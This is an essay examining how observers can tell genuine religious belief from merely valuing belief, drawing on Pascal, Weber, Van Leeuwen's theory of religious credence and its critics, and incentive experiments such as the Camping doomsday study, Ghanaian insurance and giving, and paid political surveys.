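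Pascal imagines a man who accepts the argument but cannot believe. The man has belief in belief in a very pure form, because he has concluded that believing would be enormously useful and he still doesn't believe. Pascal tells him to work on his passions instead of looking for more proofs, and to copy people who once had the same trouble. They began by acting as though they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal predicts that doing the same will naturally make the man believe too.

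The man knows why he is taking the holy water, so he can't reasonably treat it as a sign that he already believes. Pascal's advice doesn't depend on that inference. Elsewhere in the *Pensées* he writes that custom trains the automatic part of us, which then carries the mind along without its noticing. The man will also spend his time with believers and give up pleasures that made him unwilling to believe. None of this requires him to forget his motive, just as someone who takes up running to learn to enjoy it can succeed without forgetting why they started.

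If the advice works, the man will believe in God a few years after he starts going to mass. An observer couldn't see the change, and would be wrong to conclude from his attendance in the first week that he already believed.

### Calvinists and the signs of election

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), the sociologist Max Weber described Calvinists who had the opposite problem. They firmly believed in God, and also believed that he had decided before creating the world whom to save and whom to damn, and that nothing they did could change his decision. Calvin thought believers should be content to trust in Christ, but Weber argued that many of Calvin's followers could not bear the uncertainty and wanted to know whether they were among the chosen.

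According to Weber, pastors gave them two kinds of advice. One was that they had a duty to consider themselves chosen and to fight off any doubt as a temptation, because a lack of confidence was a sign of insufficient faith. The other was to work hard and methodically in their occupation, which would help them feel confident. Good works were a sign of salvation but could not earn it, so hard work, like keeping an arm in the cold water, could only suggest that people already had what they wanted.

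*A Response to Prelec* gives the example of a Calvinist considering a single sin. The sin's outcome utility is positive, because it is enjoyable and cannot change God's decision. But its diagnostic utility is negative, because one of the chosen would presumably resist. One sin might be terrible news, while another day of honest work would be only slightly good news, so the Calvinist can never do enough to be sure. Historians have questioned how many ordinary Calvinists felt this anxiety, since Weber relied heavily on what pastors wrote.

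If Weber is even partly right, people can self-signal without doubting the doctrine. His Calvinists examined their conduct because they were convinced that God existed and had already settled their eternal fate. An observer who learns that a woman prays to reassure herself should therefore find out what she is worried about. She may fear that there is no God, or she may take God's existence for granted and fear that her own faith is too weak.

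### What an observer may infer

When bedtime prayers don't distinguish believers from doubters, an observer can look at what people do after missing a prayer through no choice of their own. Diagnostic utility comes only from choices, so such a lapse tells people nothing about their own faith. Suppose a man who prays every night for his sick daughter misses a prayer because he is under anaesthetic. If he prays mainly to reassure himself about his faith, he has little reason to make up for it. If he thinks his prayers help his daughter, he will probably want to pray for her as soon as he wakes. The test is imperfect because some religions require people to make up missed prayers, and some people do so out of habit. It also can't separate a man who is convinced that prayer works from one who, like Cy, thinks it is worth trying.

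A person's own testimony is harder to use as evidence if they have convinced themselves, because they will say sincerely that they believe. *Protesting too much* points out that if self-signalling succeeds and other people admire the trait, the person may go on to deceive others without guilt. But someone who has fully convinced themselves may not be deceiving anyone, since they may now have the belief they were pretending to have.

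This possibility gives an observer a reason to consider how long a ritual has lasted. Suppose 100 people who don't believe in God, but would like to, start praying every night (the figures are invented). A year later, 30 of them believe and still pray. Of the other 70, 35 have stopped praying. An observer who inferred belief from prayer would be wrong about all 100 people on the first night, but a year later would be right about 30 of the 65 who still pray, or 46%. The extra nights are informative here, unlike when people's motives stayed the same, because some people have come to believe and some of the others have stopped praying.

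The people who changed may not know when it happened. A woman who started to pray because she wanted to believe may notice, years later, that she has begun to thank God without thinking about what this shows about her.

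## Do religious people hold doctrines the way they hold ordinary facts?

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues that many people who sincerely profess a doctrine hold it differently from the way they hold ordinary facts. The woman who catches herself thanking God seems to have become a believer, but he would also want to know whether God enters her thinking at other times, such as when she does her accounts. If he is right, dividing people into those who believe and those who only value belief leaves out a large group.

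### Two ways of holding an idea

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, distinguishes what people think from how they think it. One person can believe that coffee is acidic while another only considers it as a hypothesis. He suspects that "belief" names at least two attitudes, as "jade" names two minerals. A woman who missed the news of Margaret Thatcher's death in April 2013 might believe that Thatcher is alive, and a devout Christian believes that Jesus is alive. Van Leeuwen calls the first attitude factual belief and the second religious credence.

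In his book *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), he gives factual belief four characteristics:

- It is involuntary. Someone who sees their bicycle in the garage can't choose to believe that it isn't there.
- It yields to evidence. If the garage turns out to be empty, the belief disappears.
- It guides action in every setting where its content is relevant. Facts about Napoleon don't usually affect how people order pizza, but they would if the shop gave a discount for knowing them.
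- It governs other kinds of thinking. People who imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat go on to imagine it sinking, because they know that marble sinks. They don't go on to believe that the statue is at the bottom of the sea.

Make-believe has none of these characteristics, but it relies on factual belief throughout. In an experiment by Golomb and Kuersten, adults and children pretended that a piece of Playdough was a cookie. When an adult actually bit into it, the children were surprised, so they must have known all along that it was Playdough.

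Van Leeuwen thinks religious credence resembles make-believe in these respects, though it matters far more to people, forms part of their identity and tells them how they ought to live. People can add to it freely, as religious specialists among the Kwaio of the Solomon Islands do when they improvise new details about their ancestors. They don't improvise ordinary facts, such as which nuts are in the cupboard. Religious credence also depends on special authorities. Sauvayre, who studied people leaving cults, found that a conflict of values set off the last stage of doubt in 71% of cases, for example when a member decided that the guru had behaved immorally.

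The figure on cults is weaker support than it looks. If part of the doctrine is that the guru is holy, his bad behaviour is evidence against the doctrine, and members who leave because of that behaviour are responding to evidence.

None of this implies that religious doctrines are false, or that people know they are engaged in anything like make-believe. Van Leeuwen thinks they often don't know this.

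### How religious credence differs from belief in belief

Suppose Fay holds the doctrine of her church as a religious credence. When she says her evening prayers, she is talking to God and doesn't feel that she is pretending. On Tuesday afternoon she pads an invoice, and the idea that God is watching does not affect her. Ben thinks it is good to believe the doctrine but considers it almost certainly false, even while he prays.

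Fay's attitude is about God, while Ben's is about believing in God. Ben's attitude may even be a factual belief by Van Leeuwen's standards. He can't help thinking it is good to be a believer, he still thinks so at the office, and he might change his mind if he learned that believers were no kinder than anyone else.

| | What the attitude is about | Where it guides conduct | What might end it |
|---|---|---|---|
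| Ana (factual belief) | God | Wherever God's existence is relevant | Evidence that there is no God |
| Fay (religious credence) | God | At prayer, in church, or when someone challenges her faith | Losing trust in her religious leaders |
| Ben (belief in belief) | Believing in God | Wherever being a believer matters to him | Evidence that believing does no good |

The attitudes can also occur together. Fay may think it very important to believe in God, and may have adopted the doctrine for that reason. If someone asks whether she believes, she will say yes and mean it. Some philosophers would still describe her as in between believing and not believing.

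### Shopkeepers, ancestors and Sundays

The most important evidence for the theory is about how setting affects behavior. In *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, Van Leeuwen cites a study by Duhaime in which Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco played one-off games where they could give to charity. All of the shopkeepers who chose while the call to prayer was audible picked the most charitable option, compared with fewer than half of those who chose in the 20 minutes after it ended.

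Van Leeuwen argues that if the shopkeepers factually believed that God watches and judges them, the belief should have influenced them just as much 15 minutes later. But a driver who knows the speed limit all day may still slow down on seeing a police car, because the car reminds them of it. The call may likewise have reminded the shopkeepers of something they factually believed. It might also have affected someone like Ben, by reminding him what kind of person he wanted to be.

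The other main study took place among the Vezo of Madagascar. Astuti and Harris told some participants a story about a dead person that involved religious ritual, and others a story that described a corpse in naturalistic terms. They asked both groups whether the dead person could see, think and so on. People who had heard the ritual story were more likely to say yes. Researchers found similar effects in Spain, in Texas and on Vanuatu.

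Van Leeuwen thinks that anyone who recognises only one kind of belief will struggle to explain this. They would have to attribute a very odd belief to the Vezo, for example that an ancestor can see during a ritual but becomes a lifeless corpse when the ritual ends. He finds it simpler to say that the Vezo factually believe the ancestor is a corpse and have a religious credence that the ancestor can see.

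A less odd possibility is that people who think the body dies and the spirit survives take a question about a corpse to be about the body and a question about an ancestor to be about the spirit. They could then give different answers without changing their minds. The study also compared different people, so it didn't observe anyone switching. In a footnote, Van Leeuwen discusses a study by Bek and Lock in which people expressed as much belief in an afterlife with no prompt as after an emotional one, and less after a biological one. This suggests that thinking about biology can suppress a belief that people otherwise have. He replies that the emotional prompt wasn't religious, and that the belief still depended to some extent on the setting.

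His other examples come from everyday life. Edelman found that people in predominantly Christian American states looked at less pornography than the rest of the country on Sundays, but more on other days. The study compared populations, so the people who abstained on Sundays may not be the ones who looked at more on other days. Even if they were, people often give in to temptation while believing that they shouldn't, as when they smoke despite knowing the harm it does.

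Van Leeuwen also relied on an experiment in which people reported less belief in God after looking at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker*. Sanchez and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 with many more participants and found no such effect, so the original result no longer supports his argument.

### The physicist and the playground

In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (2017), the philosopher Neil Levy objects that people's beliefs about matters outside religion also shift from one situation to another, and that their religious beliefs often guide what they do across many situations. Adults who have studied mechanics at college, for instance, still use untrained intuition to predict how objects will move. A physicist knows that a ball falls ½gt² in t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, but doesn't use the formula to catch one.

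Levy thinks religious doctrines can be similarly hard to use. They may not come to mind, or may be awkward to reason with, and then they don't seem true. They come to mind more easily in a church.

Van Leeuwen replies that the idea that God is watching, unlike a formula, is easy to understand. Children grasp it at once, and research on religion suggests that popular ideas about gods spread because people find them easy to think about. He doubts that the call to prayer could make the idea easier for the shopkeepers to understand, or that it could become difficult again within minutes. He instead compares the shopkeepers to a child on a playground who is pretending that red blocks are cookies. The child will hand you a block if you ask for a cookie during the game, but is more likely to hand you a real cookie if you ask afterward.

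This is a good answer to the suggestion that doctrines are hard to understand, but Levy also mentions whether they come to mind. People can forget an idea that is easy to understand, as when a driver who knows the tank is nearly empty goes straight past a petrol station. Van Leeuwen accepts that people can forget to act on factual beliefs, so a lapse can count against factual belief only if it continues after a reminder. Suppose a colleague remarks, as Fay pads the invoice, that God sees everything. If Fay agrees and keeps padding it, forgetting no longer explains the behaviour, though weakness of will might.

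Van Leeuwen also replies that many of Levy's examples aren't factual beliefs in his sense. Levy discusses the dissonance experiments, in which people changed their opinion of a dull task after praising it. Van Leeuwen says that judging a task dull is partly an evaluation, and that believing one had completed the task would be a better example of a factual belief. He can define his term this way, but if an everyday opinion about a boring task isn't a factual belief, a doctrine can fail to be one without being much like make-believe, and might just be like most other opinions that people care about.

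### People who act on doctrine every day

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne think Van Leeuwen underestimates how seriously people take their religions. In *Maarten Boudry on the nature of religious beliefs*, Coyne (2016) summarises their view that religious people often believe much of their doctrine as fact, including the creation story in Genesis and the inerrancy of the Qur'an. They cite what people do because of their religion as evidence. They also argue that irrational beliefs in general can resist refutation or contradict each other, so there is no need to posit a separate attitude when religious beliefs do the same.

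Some conduct is very hard to explain without factual belief. In 2008 an eleven-year-old girl in Wisconsin died of untreated diabetes while her parents prayed for her instead of taking her to a doctor. If they had only valued being believers, as Ben does, they would have had to value it more than their daughter's life. It is far more likely that they expected God to heal her.

In his reply to Boudry and Coyne, Van Leeuwen contrasts fakers, who believe nothing they profess, with fanatics, who hold all their doctrines as facts. He thinks ordinary religious people are neither, so we need another term for them. Coyne (2015), in *I’m a philosopher! I haz a paper with Maarten Boudry on religious belief*, answers that he and Boudry never claimed people fall on a scale between the two. They can agree that most people are in the middle and still think those people factually believe a good part of their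 religion.

Terrorists who act on religious doctrine are a harder case for Van Leeuwen. In a note to the reply, he suggests calling their attitude "extremist credence" rather than factual belief, because evidence doesn't shake it. The label may be useful, but it means an attitude can guide what someone does far from any place of worship and still not be a factual belief. It makes little difference to an observer who wants to know whether a terrorist thinks the doctrine is true, because a man who plans his own death around a promised paradise presumably expects to get there.

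A radio host raised a gentler version of the objection, telling Van Leeuwen that for a Christian like Kierkegaard, real faith is demanding and lasts all week. Van Leeuwen replies in *Working for Faith* that this supports his theory, because even very devout people have to work at acting as though God exists, while nobody has to struggle to act on the belief that gravity exists.

It is easy to act on a belief in gravity because we constantly feel its effects. But someone with high blood pressure who feels well may struggle to take their tablets every morning, even though they believe the doctor. Acting on a factual belief can be hard when its object is invisible and the consequences are far off, and the same is true of belief in God.

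### Doubt as a rival explanation

Much of what Van Leeuwen attributes to a separate attitude could be ordinary uncertainty. His book describes a member of the Vineyard, an evangelical movement, who got a shock from a coffeemaker. In religious settings this person called the shock a demonic attack, but also repaired the machine. People who pray for healing usually see a doctor too.

We would expect people who factually believe that prayer heals, but aren't certain of it, to see a doctor as well. Suppose a man is 75% sure that prayer will cure him, and thinks that if it doesn't, a doctor has an 80% chance of doing so. If he only prays, he has a 75% chance of recovery by his own estimate. If he also sees the doctor, his chance is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 95%, so it would be foolish not to go.

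But uncertainty alone doesn't explain why people would act on a doctrine only at some times. If Fay is 75% sure on Sunday that God is watching, she should still be 75% sure on Tuesday. The call-to-prayer study is therefore more useful to Van Leeuwen than examples of believers who see doctors, if he can rule out the effect of reminders.

Someone who knows that the Earth is billions of years old can imagine without strain that it is young. If religious credence works like imagining, believers should be just as comfortable combining Genesis with geology. Yet many reject the geology or decide that Genesis is a metaphor, which suggests they feel that the two can't both be true.

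Van Leeuwen predicted in 2014 that creationists' rejection of geology will also turn out to be a religious credence, formed because they felt that geologists were challenging their identity. If so, it should also depend on the setting. He cites Marcus Ross, who believed that the Earth was less than 10,000 years old but earned a doctorate in geoscience with a dissertation about marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago. Ross fits the prediction well, but a student who factually believed in a young Earth could also have written what his examiners required, so we would need to know what Ross expected to find when he dug.

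### How common is religious credence?

Konrad Talmont-Kaminski (2016), in a commentary also titled *Religious credence is not factual belief*, thinks the difference Van Leeuwen describes is real but less clear-cut than he claims. For example, people who perform a rain dance expect rain, and evidence can count against that expectation. Talmont-Kaminski also points out that Van Leeuwen hasn't shown that the characteristics on his lists regularly occur together. To show that, researchers would have to measure each characteristic in a representative sample of attitudes from several cultures and see whether the results form two clusters.

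Talmont-Kaminski explains the difference socially. When a stranger tells us where to find a petrol station, we consider both whether the location is plausible and whether the stranger is likely to know. He thinks religious institutions encourage people to judge the source rather than the claim. This protects doctrines that are useful because they make people treat each other well, whether or not the doctrines are true. But a threat of divine punishment only works if people consider the punishment a real possibility, so he concludes that religious credence can't be very different from belief.

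Van Leeuwen has a partial answer. He treats factual belief and religious credence as two common positions in a range of attitudes, and he allows for mixtures. The shopkeepers' generosity during the call to prayer also suggests that an idea can strongly motivate people for a few minutes without governing the rest of their day. But neither point shows that the characteristics tend to occur together.

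Three commentaries in the religion and science journal *Zygon* treated Van Leeuwen's 2023 book as an account of all religious belief. He replied that he claims only that both attitudes exist and that religious credence resembles imagining in many of the ways that it differs from factual belief. He does think that "many (and probably most)" people hold their religious ideas in two layers, but he calls this an empirical question for each community. He offers no survey of how many people hold a given doctrine in each way. Until someone conducts one, an observer has no good basis for assuming that a particular churchgoer is like Fay rather than Ana.

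In another objection, the commentators Alberto Cavallarin and Hans Van Eyghen compared religious credence to what philosophers call hinges, convictions so basic that people can't make sense of doubting them, such as the conviction that the external world exists. Van Leeuwen accepts that God's existence may be a hinge for some people. But many believers often doubt it, and few would find it senseless to doubt that Jonah spent three days inside a whale.

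Lluis Oviedo argues that two "maps" are too few, since people use different ones to negotiate a loan and to enjoy a concert. Van Leeuwen replies that these are different subjects, whereas his two layers are different ways of treating the same subject. Konrad Szocik argues that believers differ from other people in what they think about, not in how they think about it, and that the success of fake news shows how well factual beliefs can resist evidence. Van Leeuwen answers that people can take many attitudes to any one idea, and refers Szocik to the book's discussion of fake news. Szocik's example still matters for inferring factual beliefs from conduct, because refusing to change one's mind is poor evidence that a belief isn't factual.

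### Praying alone at the same time every night

Solitary prayer still has a religious setting, even without an audience. Someone who kneels by the same bed at ten o'clock every night has a special time, place and posture for prayer. Van Leeuwen predicts that religions will have many such arrangements, including shrines, holidays and prayer times, because they activate religious ideas that people otherwise tend not to use. Fay should therefore pray at night almost as reliably as Ana. If 90% of people like Ana and 80% of people like Fay do so, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and seeing someone pray at night would raise an observer's probability that the person holds a factual belief only from 0.5 to 0.53.

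Praying in a crisis is not much better evidence. Van Leeuwen counts death, unexplained illness and extraordinary coincidences among the triggers of religious credence, so a prayer in a hospital corridor still occurs in a setting that triggers it. To distinguish Ana from Fay, an observer needs to look at their everyday decisions.

The best evidence that someone believes a doctrine is conduct that makes sense if the doctrine is true but that nobody would regard as devout. Honesty at work is an obvious candidate, but it doesn't always distinguish believers from people who want to be believers. Ben, who wants to be one, may refuse to pad an invoice because a believer would refuse.

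Suppose a motorist keeps a saint's medal in his car and says that it halves his risk of an accident. He thinks that without the medal he would have a 5% chance each year of a £10,000 crash, an expected loss of £500. If the medal works, the expected loss is £250. An insurer offers to cover the damage for £400. If he factually believes what he says about the medal, the policy will look like poor value to him. If he has only a religious credence about the medal, or only thinks it good to believe in such things, he will probably value the policy as if the medal weren't there.

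Turning down the policy would be more informative than buying it, because cautious people often pay more for insurance than they expect to lose. Suppose 30% of motorists who factually believe in the medal decline, compared with 3% of those who don't. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.5 that a motorist factually believes should raise it to 0.91 if the motorist declines, but lower it only to 0.42 if the motorist buys.

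According to the anthropologist Scott Atran, the Itza' Maya say that some people turn into animals but don't worry that the meat on their plate might be human. Van Leeuwen concludes from this lack of worry that they don't factually believe in the transformations. They might, however, think the transformations are too rare to worry about, just as people who believe in food poisoning still eat in restaurants. It would help to know whether they hesitate to eat an animal that appeared on the night a neighbour vanished.

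Tests of this kind work only for doctrines that affect everyday decisions. Christians and Muslims disagree about whether God is a trinity, but neither view affects whether someone should insure a car.

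## Which tests have separated believing from valuing belief?

The insurer's offer to the motorist with the saint's medal and the announcement that a fast earns less merit both change what a person stands to gain if a doctrine is true (B in the rule pB + s + v > c), but not how much they value being a believer (v). Both should therefore affect the behavior of someone who acts for God's reward, but not of someone who acts in order to be a believer.

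Researchers can't change the rewards people expect from God, so they have used other incentives. Economists have offered churchgoers money that would be worth having only if a doctrine were false, and have given them some of the protection they would otherwise seek from God. Political scientists have tried making loyalty more important to supporters of political parties while leaving the reward for being right unchanged.

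### Money after the end of the world

Harold Camping, the president of Family Radio, a Christian radio network in California, predicted that God would take the saved up to heaven on 21 May 2011. Everyone else would suffer on Earth until 21 October, when God would destroy it. Camping dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC. In the Bible, God gives Noah seven days' warning of the flood, and another verse compares a day to a thousand years, so Camping concluded that the end would come 7,000 years after the flood. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards.

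In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used Camping's prophecy to measure belief. If Camping was right, money would be useless after 21 May, because the saved wouldn't need it and nobody else could enjoy it. Someone certain of the prophecy should therefore prefer $5 now to any amount after that date.

On 8 and 15 May, the researchers set up a table outside the hall where Camping led a Bible study. On 14 May they did the same at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return and judge the world, but they believe nobody can know the date. The researchers surveyed 27 people at the Bible study and 29 Adventists. They excluded a mother and daughter from the Bible study group because the mother had tried to discuss the experiment. They also excluded two people who were only observing Family Radio, which left 23 followers.

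Each participant saw a page of 50 amounts between $1 and $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the participant's choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew one of 50 balls marked with the same amounts. If the participant had circled the amount drawn, they received a cheque for it dated four weeks later; otherwise, they received a $5 cheque dated that day.

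This procedure rewards honesty. The ball determines how much the later cheque is worth, so nobody can get a bigger one by overstating the least they would accept. A woman who would be happy with $20 later but circles only amounts above $100 will miss out on $50 if the researchers draw that amount.

The smallest amount that someone circles indicates how likely they think the end of the world is. The median Adventist wanted at least $7, which suggests that people who don't expect the world to end in May want about $7 in four weeks to give up $5 today. If a follower is equally patient, believes the prophecy to degree p and cares only about the average payment, the smallest acceptable amount is 7/(1 − p). Someone with Ana's degree of belief, 0.8, would want at least $35. Ben and Cy, who think their doctrine is almost certainly false, would accept less than $7.50.

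Of the 23 followers, 22 turned down every amount, including $500. The formula implies that their degree of belief was at least 0.986. The remaining follower would accept $200, which implies about 0.965. These estimates assume that participants weren't cautious about risk, but Augenblick and colleagues show that caution would make the true figures higher. The Adventists wanted about $20 on average.

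Augenblick and colleagues conclude that the followers were sincere. Participants chose privately and anonymously, and the payment procedure looked the same whichever cheque they received. People who professed the prophecy only to please other followers should have chosen like the Adventists, since nobody would find out. The Adventists' choices also make it less likely that the followers misunderstood the task or doubted that the researchers would pay, although Camping's followers may have been more suspicious of economists than the Adventists.

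### Refusing money as an act of faith

Privacy rules out people like Dee, who only want their neighbours' good opinion, but not people like Ben. A follower who privately expected to be at work on 23 May might still have felt that circling $500 would be a betrayal, and preferred to lose the money.

The experiment gives some evidence about whether refusing was a gesture, because the researchers varied how much money it cost. For some participants the choice counted if one coin came up heads, a 50% chance. For others it counted only if four coins all came up heads, a 6% chance. If the choice counted, someone who accepted every amount above $5 would get $79 on average. A follower who secretly expected life to go on therefore gave up about $37 on average by refusing everything in the first condition, and less than $5 in the second. If the gesture was worth $20 to such followers, they should have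 refused everything only in the second condition. The researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions.

That is weak evidence, since only 23 followers were divided between the conditions, and $37 isn't much to someone who has spent months warning strangers about the end of the world. Augenblick and colleagues would have liked to offer more, and wondered whether followers would also have passed up $5,000 or $5 million, but research ethics rules prevented them from offering sums that might seem coercive.

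Followers might also have refused because they thought God was watching. The researchers model salvation as depending on what a person believes and assume that what the person circles has no effect on it, but a follower could easily have thought otherwise. Someone like Cy, who thinks the prophecy has a 1% chance of being true, might turn down $500 in case accepting it kept him out of heaven, and so behave exactly like a person who was certain.

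Followers' behaviour elsewhere makes sincere belief more likely. Newspapers reported that some were emptying their bank accounts or winding down their businesses, and several participants told the researchers that they were making similar decisions. The researchers also read 1,538 messages that followers posted on an online forum in the month before and the month after 21 May. In the last few days before 21 May, people said goodbye to each other. Two hours after the predicted time, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the event would happen at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the essay had ignored daylight saving time. New dates kept appearing until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgement had taken place.

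These followers made their excuses after the prediction failed, whereas the man with the dragon in his garage had his ready before anyone took a measurement. The followers' first excuses were new predictions that could fail within hours. We would expect this if the failure surprised them. But the people on the forum weren't necessarily those in the experiment, and the researchers couldn't contact the participants again because they had promised anonymity.

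The participants weren't typical even of Camping's audience, because they had come to hear him in person less than two weeks before the date and most of his listeners had not. About half of those who considered taking part withdrew after reading the consent form. Some told the researchers that the experiment seemed too much like gambling, or like work on the Sabbath. Augenblick and colleagues infer that the strictest members stayed away, which would make the result more impressive. But followers with private doubts also had a reason to avoid a test of their faith, so the participants may have been either more or less convinced than those who stayed away.

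The researchers also conclude that the followers had chosen to believe. In their model, people start with an honest estimate of how likely the prophecy is. They can replace it with complete certainty if they think that certainty will save them, but must then act on it. They resemble the man whom Pascal advised to take holy water, but they don't need his years of practice. Augenblick and colleagues argue that the prophecy was too recent for anyone to have learned it as a child, that most Christian authorities rejected it, and that accepting it meant deciding how to read ambiguous verses. All of this is compatible with choice, but people can also be persuaded by a bad argument without choosing to be. The refusals show how strongly the followers believed, but would have been the same whether or not they had chosen to believe.

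If the researchers are right about the choice, many of these people had belief in belief first and came to believe because of it. The model assumes that anyone who chooses certainty acts accordingly, so it leaves out those who want to be certain and fail, the people an observer most needs to identify.

Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues described *The economics of faith* (2016) as the first study, to their knowledge, to use incentives to measure religious beliefs. One reason nobody had done so before is that few doctrines give a date for what they predict. The Adventists, for example, gave on average about a 40% chance that judgement day would come in their lifetime. The same experiment couldn't have measured that belief, because it hardly affects whether to accept a cheque payable in four weeks.

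### Insurance and offerings in Ghana

A test doesn't need a date if the doctrine says that God protects people in everyday life. Pentecostal preachers in Ghana often teach that God soon rewards those who give, and that the rewards include money and safety. One told a congregation, "The Lord will remember your offering; it is comprehensive assurance." If churchgoers believe this, they should give less when they have ordinary insurance, because the policy replaces part of what they expect from God.

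In *God Insures Those Who Pay?* (2020), Auriol, Lassébie and colleagues tested this with members of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, in Accra. They recruited 576 people in 2015 and 494 more in 2019. At the start of each session, a participant picked one of three envelopes to determine the treatment for everyone present. In some sessions, the researchers explained a funeral insurance policy and enrolled everyone for free. In others, they explained the policy but enrolled nobody, and in the rest they didn't discuss insurance. The policy would pay 1,000 cedis, about $265 in 2015, if the participant or a chosen family member died within a year.

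Participants then made ten decisions, each dividing a sum slightly less than an average day's income between two recipients. The possible recipients were the participant, the participant's own church, a charity for street children, and a national day of prayer and thanksgiving. Gifts to the church were anonymous in some decisions and carried the giver's name in others. A computer later picked one of the ten decisions at random, and the researchers paid out the money as the participant had divided it. The researchers held the sessions away from the churches and put dividers between participants.

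Insurance makes people slightly better off, so people who give to the church only because they enjoy giving should give a little more once they have it. Auriol and colleagues therefore treat a fall in giving as a sign that people gave partly to cope with risk. People might give so that their congregation will help them when they need it. Every church in the study had a welfare fund, and most of the church leaders whom the researchers interviewed said that members had to show commitment before the church would help with their funerals. If people give for this reason, insurance should reduce gifts to the church but not to street children, who can't offer such help. If people expect God to reward generosity in general, insurance should reduce gifts to all three recipients.

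Suppose a woman thinks that giving 7 cedis to any good cause will lead God to lower the chance of a death in her family this year by half a percentage point. If a funeral would cost 2,000 cedis, the gift saves her 10 cedis on average. If insurance pays half the bill, the gift saves her only 5, and she may decide not to give. In practice, we should expect insurance to have only a small effect on giving, because it does nothing about grief, presumably her main reason for wanting God's protection.

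The results from ordinary weeks, with 849 participants across both years, followed the third pattern. On average, people gave away 49% of the money. Those who had the insurance gave less than those who had only heard about it. The difference was 5.6% of the total sum for the church, 6.9% for the street children and 5.2% for the day of thanksgiving. Insurance did not reduce gifts that carried the giver's name more than it reduced anonymous ones, though it should have if people were giving mainly to earn their congregation's help.

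The policy reduced B in the rule, so Ana and Cy would give less, while Ben, who gives because that is what a believer does, would give the same amount. The experiment therefore suggests that some of these churchgoers were not like Ben, or at least not only like him. It doesn't show whether they were like Ana or like Cy, because a small chance that God rewards generosity might justify a small gift.

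### What else could lower the offerings

Talking about death may frighten people, and frightened people may be more generous to everyone. Both groups in the main comparison heard the policy explained, but only one received insurance. If the insurance calmed people, they might have given less without thinking about what God would do in return. In the first wave, hearing about the policy without getting it raised gifts to the church by about 7% of the sum, compared with hearing nothing. Enrolment roughly cancelled this increase, as it would if the insurance had relieved a fear that the researchers had just caused. In the second wave, hearing about insurance didn't raise gifts to the church, but enrolment still reduced them, which counts against this explanation.

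The second wave was less convincing in other ways. Insured people gave 4.4% less of the sum to the church, a marginally significant difference, and 4.6% less to street children, which was not significant. Gifts to the day of thanksgiving hardly changed. Auriol and colleagues point out that inflation had reduced the policy's real value by more than a third, and that the year's thanksgiving had just taken place. Both are good reasons to expect weaker results, but most of the evidence about thanksgiving still comes from the first wave.

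The effect reversed during revival weeks, when members attend church daily and pastors press them to give. Several churches held these weeks during the experiment, and members who took part then gave more if they had insurance. The researchers hadn't planned for this in 2015, so in 2019 they randomly assigned some members to attend during a revival week. Many didn't come in their assigned week, but among those assigned to revival weeks, insurance raised gifts to the church by about 7% of the sum.

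Auriol and colleagues explain that people who already give a lot feel well protected, so they treat the insurance as extra income and give some of it away. This may be right, and it predicted the 2019 result. But it makes the theory harder to test, because a fall in giving now counts as evidence that people expect God to protect them, and a rise can count as evidence that they already feel protected. To predict whether giving will rise or fall in a particular congregation, a researcher would need a separate measure of how protected its members feel.

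The participants' answers to a questionnaire give mixed support to the idea that they expected divine protection. Fewer than 2% said that God was not involved in their finances, and 21% saw a spiritual dimension in the last death in their family. But people who gave more spiritual reasons for going to church didn't respond differently to insurance, perhaps because nearly everyone gave such reasons. The people who relied most on the church for friends and financial help cut their gifts more, both to the church and to street children. Auriol and colleagues accept that help from the congregation probably matters too.

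On balance, the expectation of divine protection best explains the fall in gifts to recipients that could never repay the giver. But this conclusion is about averages. Nobody made the same choices both with and without insurance, so the experiment can't identify which members expected protection and which valued being the sort of person who gives.

### Paying people to be right

Supporters of political parties also have reasons to say things they may not believe. Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. When a national survey asked about unemployment in 1988, over 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats. The Democrats may have thought it had got worse, or been reluctant to say anything good about Reagan.

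Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, paid people for correct answers to test whether the answers people usually give reflect what they believe. They asked nationally representative samples of Americans, 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, about matters such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. In 2004, a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, a third of the respondents earned $2 for each correct answer, and another third were unpaid but read an appeal to answer as accurately as they could. Both the payments and the appeal significantly reduced the differences between Republicans' and Democrats' answers.

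In the second survey, the researchers also mentioned President Bush in every question for a randomly chosen half of the respondents, to remind them that the answers would reflect on his party. This raised the value of loyalty without changing the reward for accuracy, the reverse of what payment does, and it made partisans more likely to choose the answer that suited their side. Together, the effects of the payments and the reminders suggest that people answer factual questions partly according to what they think is true and partly according to what they would like to say.

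In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. They similarly concluded that the gap in beliefs may be "more illusory than real". According to Pacific Standard's *Democrats and Republicans Are Full of It—and They Know It*, their first experiment gave 419 Democrats and Republicans a short quiz in 2008, with questions such as how many soldiers had died in Iraq, and offered half of them a reward for correct answers.

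Paying people for answering "don't know" helps because some have no belief to report. Suppose a survey pays $1 for a correct answer and 40 cents for "don't know". Someone who only wants the money should give an answer if they think it has more than a 40% chance of being right. A Democrat who confidently says that unemployment rose, but switches to "don't know" when offered these payments, shows that they thought the chance it rose was below 40%. They were much less confident than their first answer suggested, but they weren't hiding a belief that unemployment fell.

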